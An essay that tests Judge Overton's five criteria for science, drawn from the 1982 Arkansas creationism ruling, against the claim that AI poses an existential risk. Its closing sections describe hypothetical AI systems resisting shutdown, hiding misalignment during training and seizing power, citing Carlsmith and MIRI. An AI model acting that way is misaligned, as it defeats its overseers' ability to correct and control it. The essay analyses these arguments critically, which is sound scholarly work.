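# Overton's five criteria for science, applied to claims of existential risk from AI

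## The 1982 ruling and its five criteria

In *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982), a lawsuit over the teaching of evolution and creation in Arkansas public schools, the federal judge William R. Overton had to decide what makes something science. His opinion of January 5, 1982, lists five "essential characteristics of science", including that a scientific claim must be testable and falsifiable. Philosophers have criticized the list from the start (Larry Laudan attacked it within the year). But it is short and plainly worded, and anyone can apply it to a claim whose scientific standing is disputed, such as the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from humanity.

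### The law and the lawsuit

The law at issue, the Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 590 of 1981*, required public schools to give "balanced treatment" to "creation-science" and "evolution-science" in lectures, textbooks and library materials. A school was exempt only if it taught neither. The Act barred religious instruction and references to religious writings, so teachers would have to present creation through "scientific evidences" alone. In its findings of fact, the legislature declared that nobody can experimentally observe, fully verify or logically falsify evolution. Creationists had therefore made falsifiability part of the dispute before any philosopher testified.

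The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which litigates over constitutional rights, organised the challenge. It brought together twenty-three plaintiffs, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas entry *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*. Twelve were clergy, including Methodists, Episcopalians, Catholics, Presbyterians and Southern Baptists. A high school biology teacher and several parents also sued. The plaintiffs mainly argued that the Act breached the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to establish a religion.

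The ACLU argued that creationism is a religion because it fails the academic standards for a scientific theory, as Heard (1981) reported in *Validity of Creation Science on Trial in Arkansas*. Taken alone, this is a poor inference, since plenty of things (chess, carpentry, ethics) are neither science nor religion. Overton applied the Supreme Court's test, under which a law must have a secular purpose, must not have the primary effect of advancing religion, and must not entangle the state excessively with religion. He found that the legislature's purpose was religious, which was enough to strike down the Act. The standing of creation science mattered for the second requirement. A law may survive if it helps a religion only as a side effect, so Arkansas would have had a defence if pupils were also learning some real science. Overton had already found that the Act advanced religion, and once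 he also found that creation science is not science, the Act had no other effect that could save it.

The five criteria had legal effect only together with a separate finding about religion. The state did not appeal, and the ruling was binding only within the court's own district. However, the US Supreme Court considered it in a later case, *Edwards v. Aguillard*, and came to a similar decision, according to the National Center for Science Education's *McLean v. Arkansas*.

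### What each criterion means

Overton credited the list to "Ruse and other science witnesses". Michael Ruse was a philosopher and historian of biology at the University of Guelph in Canada. In *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* (2021), he recalled that the plaintiffs' lawyers had doubted until the last weekend whether to risk using a philosopher. They decided they had to because the creationists were using the work of Thomas Kuhn, who had described science as proceeding inside "paradigms", frameworks that people do not adopt on evidence alone. Creationists argued that evolution and creation were simply two equally good paradigms. The lawyers wanted to answer with the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. Ruse, who did not consider himself a follower of Popper, gave them falsifiability as one of several marks of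 science.

In the judge's wording, with a short name for each, the criteria are these:

1. Natural law: science "is guided by natural law".
2. Explanation: it "has to be explanatory by reference to natural law".
3. Testability: it "is testable against the empirical world".
4. Tentativeness: its conclusions are tentative, "i.e., are not necessarily the final word".
5. Falsifiability: it "is falsifiable".

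The opinion does little to explain the criteria. The McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's transcript, *Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*, contains a fuller explanation. Ruse told the court that if he had to pick a single essential characteristic of science, it would be law, by which he meant "unguided, natural regularities". His examples included Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and Mendel's laws of inheritance. The key word is "unguided", which means that nobody makes the regularity hold or suspends it.

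Explaining something then means showing that it follows from such laws. Ruse's example was a pitched baseball that suddenly dips, so that the batter misses. The pitcher may wonder about divine intervention, but a scientist derives the dip from Galileo's laws, the laws of air resistance and initial conditions such as the speed of the throw. This requirement is stricter than the natural-law criterion, because a person can be sure that something happened naturally without knowing how. The derivation also rules out other outcomes, since a slower throw would have produced a different path. Ruse contrasted this with how creationists treat the close resemblance between the bones in a human arm, a horse's foreleg, a bat's wing and a porpoise's flipper. Creationists say that God had a special plan where such likenesses exist, and that God was working out His purpose where they are missing. In Ruse's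 view, an account that can explain anything is not a scientific explanation.

Scientists test a proposed theory by drawing inferences from it about the world and checking them in the laboratory or in nature. A good theory also leads to inferences in areas its inventor did not have in mind. Ruse testified that none of this requires an eyewitness. Nobody sees electrons, and he knew he had a heart from its thumping, though he had never seen it. The state's lawyer, David Williams, pressed him on how anyone can test a theory about the formation of the earth, or the first life on it, when nobody observed it. Ruse conceded that nobody can go back in time. But he said astronomers can look for similar events elsewhere in the universe, and chemists can mix compounds that the early earth may have had, pass sparks through them, and check whether the molecules their hypothesis predicts form. He said this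 had sometimes worked and sometimes not. Accepting such indirect evidence is important because it lets a claim about an event that nobody can rerun count as testable, provided that the claim has consequences that scientists can check.

Ruse treated falsifiability as part of testability, but Overton listed it separately. A theory is falsifiable if some conceivable evidence would count against it, and falsified if somebody has actually found such evidence. Ruse twice warned the court not to confuse the two. Evolutionary theory holds that evolution never reverses itself in any significant way, so the dinosaurs will not come back. If somebody in the far north of Canada found very old rocks full of mammals and primates, then nothing for billions of years, then mammals again, that would count heavily against the theory. Such a find is conceivable, but nobody has made one, so the theory is falsifiable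 but not falsified, as a good theory should be. Ruse's example of an unfalsifiable statement was that God is love. A believer can explain a terrible accident or the San Francisco earthquake as God working out His purpose, and nothing will make the believer give the statement up. Ruse added that Popper was not disparaging religion, only saying that it is not science.

Overton listed testability and falsifiability as separate criteria, and a claim can meet one and fail the other. "Strange lights will appear over the lake one day" can be tested by watching the lake, and a strange light would support it. But no number of nights without one would count against it, so it is not falsifiable.

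The remaining criterion is tentativeness, which Ruse described as a readiness to say at some point that "enough is enough" and give the theory up. It does not require regularly doubting one's basic principles. He compared it to a criminal conviction. A court that has found someone guilty beyond reasonable doubt accepts the verdict, but if someone else commits exactly the same crime the next week, people will look very hard at the first case again. They will look less hard if the convict's mother declares on her deathbed twenty years later that he never did it. When Williams asked what a "tentative fact" was, Ruse returned to his example of hearts. He was quite sure that both of them had one, but he could not prove it as one proves a theorem. In this sense a scientist can be tentative and extremely confident at once. Unlike the other four criteria, tentativeness describes how people hold a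 theory, which can vary considerably between people who hold the same one.

Ruse also said that the scientific community should try to be objective, public and honest, and to make its work repeatable. Overton left these ideals off his list. Leaving out repeatability helps claims about one-off events, because such events can't be repeated.

### How the Act's clauses fared

Act 590 defined creation science through six clauses, which Overton examined one at a time. He spent the most effort on "sudden creation of the universe, energy, and life from nothing". This clause fails the natural-law criterion because it depends on a supernatural intervention, and he held that it is also not explanatory, testable or falsifiable. He cited the leading creationist Duane Gish, who had written that God used processes which no longer operate anywhere in the natural universe, and that scientific investigation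 can discover nothing about them. Overton added that without the creator, the remaining clauses "explain nothing and are meaningless assertions".

He still gave each of them a few lines. The Act held that plants and animals change only within the fixed limits of "originally created kinds", but "kind" has no scientific definition. One defence witness thought there might be between 100 and 10,000 kinds, and another thought about 10,000, give or take a few thousand. Nobody could give a natural reason why change should stop at the boundary of a kind. Ruse had suggested that creationists needed the boundary because it let them accept every case of natural selection that biologists had documented, such as the English moths that grew darker as soot blackened the trees, without conceding anything.

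Overton rejected the worldwide flood because creationist writers admitted that it required supernatural intervention. He found that the "relatively recent inception" of the earth had no scientific meaning and could be understood only through creationist books, which put the earth's age at 6,000 to 20,000 years based on Old Testament genealogies. Such reasoning, he wrote, is neither the product of natural law nor explainable by it, and it is not tentative. He dismissed the separate ancestry of humans and apes as a bald assertion, and the "insufficiency" of mutation and natural selection as an incomplete negative generalisation aimed at evolution.

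The judge applied the criteria rather unevenly. He invoked testability and falsifiability by name only against creation from nothing. He did not say that the flood or the young earth is untestable, which would have been hard to argue. Under cross-examination, Ruse had agreed that people can study the earth's geology, its age and the ancestry of humans by natural laws and without miracles. He denied that creation scientists do it that way, or would accept the answer. So some of the clauses failed because of what they claimed, and others mainly because of how their supporters arrived at them and defended them. Anyone who applies the criteria to another dispute has to keep checking whether they are judging a claim or how its supporters reached and defended it.

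### Rival theories, unpopular theories and fixed conclusions

Three further points in the opinion are not specific to creation. One concerns the "two model approach", a term Overton took from the creationists. The Act assumed that there are only two accounts of origins, so that any evidence against evolution is evidence for creation. The defence relied on this assumption when it presented a calculation of how unlikely it is that life arose by a chance combination of chemicals.

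The astronomer Chandra Wickramasinghe, a defence witness, made such a calculation in his prepared statement, *Evidence in the Trial at Arkansas, December, 1981* (1981). He took about 2,000 enzymes that nearly all life needs, and supposed that at least 15 sites on each must hold one particular amino acid out of 20. That makes 30,000 sites. If each is filled at random, the chance of getting them all right is (1/20)^30,000, or roughly 1 in 10^39,000, which he gave as about 1 in 10^40,000.

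Even if the number is right, it counts only against the hypothesis that the enzymes of life came together by random shuffling. It isn't evidence against the theory of evolution, which, as the judge pointed out, starts from existing life. Getting from there to a worldwide flood and a young earth takes what he called a "leap of faith". Ruse had listed several other hypotheses about the origin of life: that it arose gradually on earth by natural law (in more than one version), that intelligent beings seeded it from space, as Francis Crick had suggested, or that it came by comet. Williams asked him whether evidence against one of two mutually exclusive models would be evidence for the other. Ruse said it would, but doubted that the models were mutually exclusive. Strictly, mutual exclusivity isn't enough, because both theories could still be false. The inference works only if the two together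 cover every possibility. "Genesis or Darwin" does not meet that condition, though "creation or no creation" may.

Wickramasinghe did not believe in creation science. He and Fred Hoyle held that life reached the earth in comets and that genetic material from space still drives its evolution. As evidence, he cited his finding that bacteria in the laboratory absorb infrared light in much the same pattern as the dust in front of a star at the centre of the galaxy. He also cited an outbreak of influenza at Eton College in 1978, in which 35 per cent of the boys fell ill on average, but only 1 of the 70 in College House did. Because this was about six standard deviations below the expected figure, he inferred that the virus had fallen from the sky in patches.

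Hardly any biologist accepted Wickramasinghe's theory, but Overton wrote that he had "at least, used scientific methodology" and that the theory met the essential characteristics of science. Ruse thought that parts of it were acceptable as scientific hypotheses, but that it ignored a great deal of evidence and that other parts crossed into religion. The five criteria do not test whether a claim is true, probable or popular, so a claim can meet all of them and still be wrong. Overton did not check the theory against each criterion, however, and it might have had difficulty with tentativeness, since Wickramasinghe told the court that denying the fossil evidence from one meteorite would take "an almost incredible perversity of logic". If the theory meets that criterion despite such statements, then tentativeness does not require a modest tone.

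In his remarks on method, Overton wrote that people may approach an inquiry however they like, but their method is not scientific if they settle the answer beforehand and "refuse to change it regardless of the evidence". Members of the Creation Research Society, for example, had to affirm that Genesis is historically and scientifically true. Henry Morris, the director of the Institute for Creation Research, had written that divine revelation is the only source of true information about creation.

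The fault lies in refusing to let anything change one's mind, since scientists often start from conclusions, many of them odd. Williams had tried to embarrass Ruse by raising the Marxism of Stephen Jay Gould, a fellow witness and a celebrated evolutionist. Ruse answered that the context in which people discover an idea is separate from the context in which they justify it. A Pythagorean reverence for the sun led Copernicus to his system, but astronomers accepted it because it worked better than Ptolemy's. An idea's disreputable origins, whether in religion, politics or science fiction, are no evidence that it is unscientific.

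### From creation science to AI

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers train it rather than write its behaviour by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until it predicts a vast body of text well. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever scored well, such as a working piece of software or an answer that people liked. Such models now write programs and operate computers for long stretches without help. Alignment is the work of getting such a system to pursue what its makers intend. Some researchers fear that training will produce systems with other aims, that systems more capable than people would act on those aims and resist correction, and that humanity could then permanently lose control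 or die out. These are separate claims, and some may hold even if others don't. Critics call the whole fear unscientific, a prophecy about machines nobody has built, which believers can reconcile with anything they see. Overton upheld a similar complaint against creation science, so his criteria are worth trying here, even though the feared catastrophe involves no miracle and, being in the future, has left no physical record to examine.

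## What philosophers objected to, and the tests that survive

The philosopher Larry Laudan set out the best-known objections to Overton's criteria in *Science at the Bar* (1982). He thought the verdict was probably right but the judge had reached it "for all the wrong reasons", as Ruse quotes him. Some of his objections are stronger than others, and some of the criteria survive them better.

### Laudan's objections

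Laudan objected mainly to Overton's finding that creation science is neither testable nor falsifiable. He argued that if this were true, creationists would be making no claims about the observable world. But they claim that the earth is a few thousand years old and that a flood once covered it, and geologists can check both claims. In his view, scientists have tested these claims and found them false. He thought opponents of creationism should say so, because this is their best argument and they can't use it after telling a court that creationism is untestable. His complaint is mostly fair. Although Overton specifically called only creation from nothing untestable, he also wrote that creation science as a whole fails to meet the essential characteristics of science.

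Laudan objected to the tentativeness criterion, arguing that only people can be tentative or dogmatic, not theories. He added that creationists had changed their views during the twentieth century in response to criticism and new evidence, and that scientists also have some principles they would be very slow to give up.

He took the judge's natural-law criterion to mean that it is unscientific to claim something exists or happened unless known laws explain it. This would disqualify a lot of good science, because scientists often establish that something happens years before they can explain it. Newton established that bodies attract one another long before anybody could say why, and Darwin argued for natural selection decades before biologists worked out the laws of heredity it depends on.

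Laudan wanted people to stop asking whether creationism is science and ask whether the evidence favours it over evolution. In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), he extended this advice to every other subject. He pointed out that philosophers since Plato had attempted demarcation, the task of telling science from non-science, without finding a line that most of them accept. He concluded that terms such as "pseudo-science" are "hollow phrases" that only express how the speaker feels.

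Advocates of intelligent design, the theory that an unnamed designer produced the complexity of living things, have quoted Laudan ever since as proof that nobody can exclude it from science. But *Laudan, demarcation and the vacuity of Intelligent design* (2006), on The Panda's Thumb, quotes his colleague Brian Leiter, who reported that Laudan rolled his eyes and chuckled at this use of his work. According to Leiter, Laudan was happy to call science good or bad depending on its results and evidence, and thought intelligent design was bad science.

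In 1984, the philosopher of religion Philip Quinn made mostly the same points as Laudan, according to Robert Pennock's *Can't philosophers tell the difference between science and religion?* (2009). Quinn mainly objected that Ruse set a bad precedent as an expert witness because his views did not represent a settled consensus among philosophers of science. Pennock answers that courts would have no expert witnesses if they required unanimity, since economists, for example, also disagree with one another. Quinn also argued that nobody can test or falsify a statement in isolation, which is harder to answer because it applies to every science.

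### How Ruse and Gross replied

Ruse's reply to Laudan was partly legal. The US Constitution forbids states to teach religion but not to teach bad science, so showing that creationism is bad science would not have been enough to win the case. Barry Gross, who had advised the American Civil Liberties Union on philosophy during the trial, complained in 1983 that Laudan had confused a constitutional conflict with "a colloquium in philosophy". He thought Laudan understood neither the standards of proof involved nor how lawyers prepare a trial. These arguments explain why the plaintiffs wanted a definition of science, but they don't show that the definition was right.

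It may not even be correct about the law. In *Creationism on Trial*, written almost twenty years after the dispute, the Australian philosopher Graham Oppy notes that Overton's argument about the Act's effect needed only a finding that pupils would learn no good science from it.

Ruse also replied on philosophical grounds that nobody can tell from its wording alone whether a claim is falsifiable. He later illustrated this with the claim that the earth is flat. The claim is falsifiable when made by people who would change their minds on seeing the masts of an approaching ship appear before the rest of it, but not when made by people who would put the masts down to an optical illusion and explain away any further evidence too.

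He thought creationists were like the second group. Ruse (1982), in *Creation-Science is Not Science*, gives an example. Creationists held that no creature had been intermediate between apes and humans. Palaeontologists pointed to the australopithecines, and creationists replied that these had brains like apes and walked on their knuckles like gorillas. But *Australopithecus afarensis* had an ape-sized brain and walked upright, and creationists then said it was like an orangutan.

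This is a good description of people who won't give up, but it concedes a lot to Laudan. If the same sentence is falsifiable when one person says it and unfalsifiable when another does, falsifiability is no longer a property of the claim and adds little to tentativeness. Popper reached a similar position. Critics argued that astrology, one of his favourite examples of a pseudoscience, must be falsifiable because scientists had thoroughly tested and refuted it. Sven Ove Hansson's survey of the debate, *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), reports Popper's answer that a doctrine stops being scientific when its promoters refuse to accept that it has failed. Popper thought this had happened to Marxism.

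Pennock has a better reply, because he finds the problem in what some creationists claim, which is that the earth is about six thousand years old but God made it look much older. The hypothesis that the earth is young and looks its age is testable and false. The hypothesis that it is young but looks old in every respect can't be tested against the ordinary view that the earth is old, because both lead us to expect exactly the same rocks. Creationists complain that their critics contradict themselves by calling creationism both unfalsifiable and falsified. Pennock explained in court that the critics are talking about different hypotheses.

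Ruse granted that many individual scientists are not tentative but stubborn, and argued that scientists as a group give up theories that fail. Geologists, for example, were convinced that the continents never move, but reversed themselves within about thirty years. This amendment is sensible, though it makes tentativeness even more clearly a matter of people and their institutions.

### Did the judge mean to define science?

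Most of Laudan's counterexamples depend on reading Overton's criteria as necessary and sufficient conditions, so that everything that meets all five is science and nothing else is. Ruse was not trying to give such conditions. He denied that anyone can define "science" the way one can define "triangle", and thought that some cases, perhaps including Freud's psychoanalysis, are borderline. But Overton called the criteria "essential characteristics", so philosophers understandably read them that way.

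Oppy thinks that Laudan and Overton meant different things by "scientific". The word can mean that a claim is about the natural world, that somebody reached it by thinking about evidence, that they thought about the evidence well, or that it is the best current opinion. The claim that the universe is about 10,000 years old is scientific in the weakest of these senses but not in the strongest. Oppy argues that Overton had one of the stronger senses in mind. Oppy's best evidence is the clause about the separate ancestry of humans and apes. This claim is compatible with natural explanation, it has consequences that scientists can check, and people could hold it tentatively, so a judge who applied the list as Laudan understood it would have had to accept the claim as scientific. Overton instead wrote that it "refers to no scientific fact or theory", which makes sense if he meant that no good,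 well-established science supports it.

Oppy also suggests that the list may describe a way of working. Good scientists do without supernatural explanations, keep even their core principles open to scrutiny, and highly value claims that have been tested empirically. People who build a theory from deliberately vague terms like "kind" and "relatively recent" place little value on testing.

This second suggestion fits Overton's ruling better. He let Wickramasinghe's theory pass because of its methodology, although it was far from the best current scientific thinking. But if the criteria describe a practice, a person can violate them while defending something true. They also no longer give a yes-or-no test of whether a claim is science. That matters little outside court, where people usually don't need one.

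### Why the next court dropped the list

In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, told biology teachers to read a statement saying that Darwin's theory "is not a fact" and to mention intelligent design as an alternative. Eleven parents sued. After 21 days of testimony in *Kitzmiller v. Dover* (2005), Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design is not science, and that teaching it in public schools is unconstitutional. He reached much the same result as the Arkansas ruling without using the five criteria.

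Pennock, the plaintiffs' expert on the philosophy of science, had advised their lawyers from the start to drop the list. He thought that some of the criteria had problems, and that defining science was needlessly ambitious when the plaintiffs only had to show that one particular thing was outside it. So they made no appeal to tentativeness or falsifiability, and relied mainly on a single ground rule, methodological naturalism. Under this rule, scientists assume in their research that uniform natural processes govern the world, and they may not explain anything by a miracle. Pennock calls this a "ballpark" demarcation. People don't need a full list of the differences between baseball and softball to see that a team relying on supernatural help is playing neither.

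He had decent evidence that scientists follow the rule. He searched indexes covering tens of thousands of peer-reviewed articles and found that very few mentioned the supernatural. Most of these were medical studies about how to deal with patients' beliefs. The leaders of the intelligent design movement also agreed it was a rule of science, and said openly that they wanted to overturn it.

Jones gave further reasons. Intelligent design relied on the same false choice between two theories as creation science had. Its main argument was that some biological systems are too complex to have evolved by small steps, but Pennock testified that this is a test of evolution, not design. Evolution also passed that test, because Pennock and colleagues had watched such systems evolve in populations of self-copying computer programs. The movement had produced no peer-reviewed research and had no programme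 of testing.

Dropping the list was good advice for that trial. But methodological naturalism can't help us judge a claim that involves nothing supernatural, and nobody on either side of the argument about AI appeals to miracles. Astrologers who believe in an undiscovered natural force would also satisfy it. To say anything useful about such cases, we need to go back to testing and deal with Quinn's objection.

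### Why a theory needs help to predict anything

The objection goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem. A theory leads to an observable prediction only when scientists add auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work, what the starting conditions were, and whether anything else is interfering. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which, so scientists have to decide what to reject.

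Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers had to decide whether a failed prediction was the fault of Newton's laws or of another assumption. Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated using those laws. They kept the laws, gave up the assumption that they knew about all the planets, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so they again searched for another planet, which they called Vulcan, near the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and in 1915 Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for the discrepancy, so this time Newton's theory had been at fault. The two failed predictions looked alike, and only further observations could show that they had different causes.

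*The Use and Abuse of Philosophy of Science*, an article by an advocate of intelligent design, also argues that scientists usually abandon a theory because the bulk of the data weighs against it, and rarely because of one decisive disproof. Its author asks whether the flat-earth theory, which is falsified and therefore falsifiable, is more scientific than Newton's theory was in 1750. This is a reasonable objection to relying on falsifiability alone. But if a failed prediction never refutes a theory by itself, people can apparently protect any theory by blaming the auxiliary assumptions, as the creationists did with the australopithecines.

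The philosopher Elliott Sober answers this in *What Is Wrong with Intelligent Design?* (2007) and other work on testing. He requires independent support for auxiliary assumptions, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on already accepting the theory under test. The assumption that Neptune existed met this requirement as soon as astronomers saw the planet through a telescope. Somebody could make the design theory predict the human eye by assuming that the designer wanted us to have exactly the eyes we have. But the only reason to believe this assumption is that we have such eyes and that somebody designed them, and the second part is the theory under test, so the assumption fails Sober's requirement. Without independent knowledge of what the designer wanted and could do, the theory gives us no idea what eyes should look like. The philosopher Ryan Nichols went further in a 2003 paper that The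 Panda's Thumb quotes, and argued that intelligent design has no content because it doesn't imply anything at all.

Sober also holds that scientists should test a theory against a rival. An observation O favours hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2, given auxiliary assumptions A, if

P(O | H1, A) > P(O | H2, A),

that is, if O is more probable supposing that H1 is true than supposing that H2 is. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly it does so. An observation of this kind is a contrastive test.

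The comparison is necessary because a low probability does not refute a hypothesis by itself. After a fair shuffle, any particular order of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, but some order always comes up. We should suspect the dealer only if another hypothesis, such as a stacked pack, makes the order we see much more probable. Likewise, Wickramasinghe's figure of 1 in 10^40,000 favours a theory only if that theory makes the enzymes of life more probable than random shuffling does.

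Contrastive testing also helps with predictions that no observation could strictly contradict, such as the prediction that strange lights will appear over a lake one day. Suppose the person making it adds that the chance is about 1 per cent each night, independently of other nights. Then the probability of 300 dark nights in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The rival claim that there are no such lights makes 300 dark nights certain, so observing them would favour the rival by about 20 to 1. That is substantial evidence, though not a falsification, since the lights may still come. If the person refuses to give a rate, there is nothing to calculate, and the dark nights don't count against the prediction. Testability and falsifiability then both mean roughly how far the possible observations could push us towards or away from a claim.

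Sober and Pennock disagree about whether claims about gods can be tested this way. Sober cites the claim that an omnipotent being wanted above all that everything in nature be purple, which seems testable and obviously false. Pennock replies that we know how wants lead to actions only in creatures like ourselves. The dispute matters less for claims about machines, which people build and can examine, but anyone who predicts a machine's behavior from what it "wants" still needs independent evidence of what that is.

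The value of a contrastive test depends on the rival chosen, because almost any theory can beat a sufficiently silly one. "This theory is false" is usually a poor rival because it doesn't make any definite observation probable. A 20 to 1 result shows how much to change our minds, but our final belief should also depend on how likely the claim was beforehand. If the odds were a million to one against it, it is still very unlikely after the test.

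### Where the demarcation debate stands

Hansson writes in his encyclopedia entry, last revised in July 2025, that scholars agree on almost all particular cases of pseudoscience, yet disagree almost completely on the general criteria that are supposed to justify those judgments. They count creationism, astrology, homeopathy, dowsing and climate change denial as pseudosciences, and dispute only a few cases, such as theories descended from Freud's. Thomas Kuhn had already noticed that he and Popper reached nearly the same verdicts using very different criteria.

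Some philosophers still look for a single criterion. Imre Lakatos, who thought it absurd that a theory could count as scientific without any evidence in its favour, proposed judging whole research programmes by whether their successive theories make surprising predictions that come true. Others prefer lists like Overton's. One author collected 70 different criteria from 21 published lists, which is too many to use. A looser option is to treat science as a family resemblance concept, in which each science has many of the typical features but none needs to have all of them.

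Hansson calls a claim unscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject, and pseudoscientific if it also belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge. Whether a claim is unscientific therefore depends on when it is made. Dolby, writing in 1987, found that the usual criteria "do not force a clear decision" about creation science, partly because it resembles respectable science of the eighteenth century. Hansson answers that a scientific view has to take account of the good reasons for which scientists rejected earlier ones. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but by Hansson's definition it is unscientific to insist today that the theory is exactly right.

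This seems correct for old disputes, and it leaves the verdict to specialists in the subject, where it probably belongs. It is less useful when the specialists disagree or the subject is new. Nobody has a settled body of knowledge about machines more capable than people, so a claim about them has little to contradict. The agreement on cases doesn't help either, since AI catastrophe is not one of them.

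### A working version of the criteria

Overton's criteria can still help us find out what supports a claim of existential risk from AI and what could count against it, but they won't settle whether the claim deserves to be called science.

Under the natural-law and explanation criteria, a prediction needs a natural mechanism, a chain of ordinary causes leading from things people can already examine to the predicted event. Laudan was right that scientists can establish a fact before they explain it, but his examples were facts they had already observed. Newton, for instance, could observe that bodies fall without knowing why. Nobody can yet observe a future event. People can sometimes predict one without a mechanism by extending a regular pattern, as Babylonian astronomers did with eclipses, but only if similar events have happened before. A prediction of an unprecedented event has to rely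 mostly on a mechanism to connect it to present evidence.

To meet the testability and falsifiability criteria, a claim needs an observation that distinguishes it from a named rival. The rival should be a view that informed people hold, and the auxiliary assumptions need independent support. An observation that both sides expected does not count, however alarming or reassuring it is.

The tentativeness criterion applies to the people who hold a claim, including those who think there is nothing to worry about. The test is whether they have said what would change their minds, and whether they changed them when it happened. A few stubborn people matter little if the group as a whole can abandon a failed theory. If it can't, that is a reason to trust the group less, but its claim may still be true.

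## The case for AI catastrophe, separated into six claims

Nobody can test "AI is an existential risk" as a single claim. Only a catastrophe would confirm it outright, and by then it would be too late for the result to be useful. Anything we observe before then bears on only some parts of the case. If AI stopped improving, for instance, that would be evidence against the claim that machines will outthink people, but it would not show whether developers could control such machines' goals. Sceptics also reject different parts of the case, so there is no single rival view to compare it with. Some expect progress to stall, while others expect very capable machines that follow instructions.

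### The six claims

Most people who expect a catastrophe rely on some version of these claims:

1. AI will far exceed human ability, perhaps quickly, because AI speeds up AI research.
2. Intelligence does not fix goals.
3. Most goals give a system reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
4. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
5. Misalignment may stay hidden until it is too late to correct, so there is only one chance to get it right.
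6. Catastrophe is therefore probable.

Claim 1 is a forecast of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades, explains the reasoning in *The Problem*. Engineers can redesign software much faster than evolution can redesign brains, so an AI that is good at AI research could help build one that is even better at it. This could happen quickly, but AI could also overtake people slowly.

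Claim 2, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't make it try to win. He also notes that the thesis is only about what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and good goals might still tend to go together in practice. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically be good, but it doesn't follow that any machine will be bad.

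Claim 3, instrumental convergence, concerns the means an AI would use to reach its goal. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in the way are obstacles, and so are people who try to switch the AI off or change its goal, because the ball is then less likely to reach the top. The claim applies only to systems that plan in pursuit of goals, so it also assumes that developers will build them. MIRI thinks they will, because an AI can't finish long and difficult tasks without persistently working around obstacles.

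Claim 4 is about training. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, and whatever goals result are a by-product. Believers often compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food. It produced people who like sweet things and who invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Carlsmith gives some weight to the rival view that AI systems may simply do what developers train them to do.

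In claim 5, misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. A misaligned system that is still weak has reason to behave well, because its makers would otherwise retrain it. To do this deliberately, it has to recognise whether it is in training or in real use, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats as a separate claim. MIRI argues that tests can't show whether a system is misaligned as long as it has no real opportunity to take over, just as watching people play a board game won't show whether they would abuse real power.

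Claim 6 depends on several unstated assumptions besides the first five claims. Even if those five are all true, people might decide not to build such a system, or might contain it when it misbehaves. The conclusion also requires that somebody put the system to use and that the system win a conflict with humans.

### How published versions combine them

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne build the case for catastrophe from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The first premise is roughly claim 1, and the second combines the other five. They then describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity might survive. The science may prove too hard, or humanity may ban the research. If extremely powerful systems do arrive, their goals may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and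 disable the dangerous ones.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5^4, or 6.25 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the probability is 1 in 10,000, and if each has a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the very optimistic figures unreasonable and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They also think their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who must explain how we survive. But the result depends on how many stories they count. A fifth story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the 6.25 per cent figure to about 3 per cent, and they accept that there may be other stories.

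Carlsmith's version has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. They concern AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave his own rough probabilities for the premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each percentage below assumes that the earlier premises are true. The second column matches each premise to the nearest of this section's six claims.

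| Premise | Nearest claim | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 1 | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | assumed in 3 | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 4 and 5 | 40% | 90% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 3 | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 5 and 6 | 40% | 95% |
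| That is an existential catastrophe | 2 | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 6 | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith calls his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He and Soares differ partly over timing. If we assume the first premise is true, which is much easier to do now than in 2021, the table's figures become about 8 per cent for Carlsmith and 81 per cent for Soares. Most of this tenfold difference comes from two premises, about how hard safe systems are to build and whether serious damage would grow into a total loss of power. On the second, Carlsmith expects failures that people survive and learn from. Soares thinks few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage but incapable of killing everyone, so he expects such warnings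 to be rare. We can look for evidence on this disagreement, which we couldn't do if we had only the overall estimates of 5 and 69 per cent.

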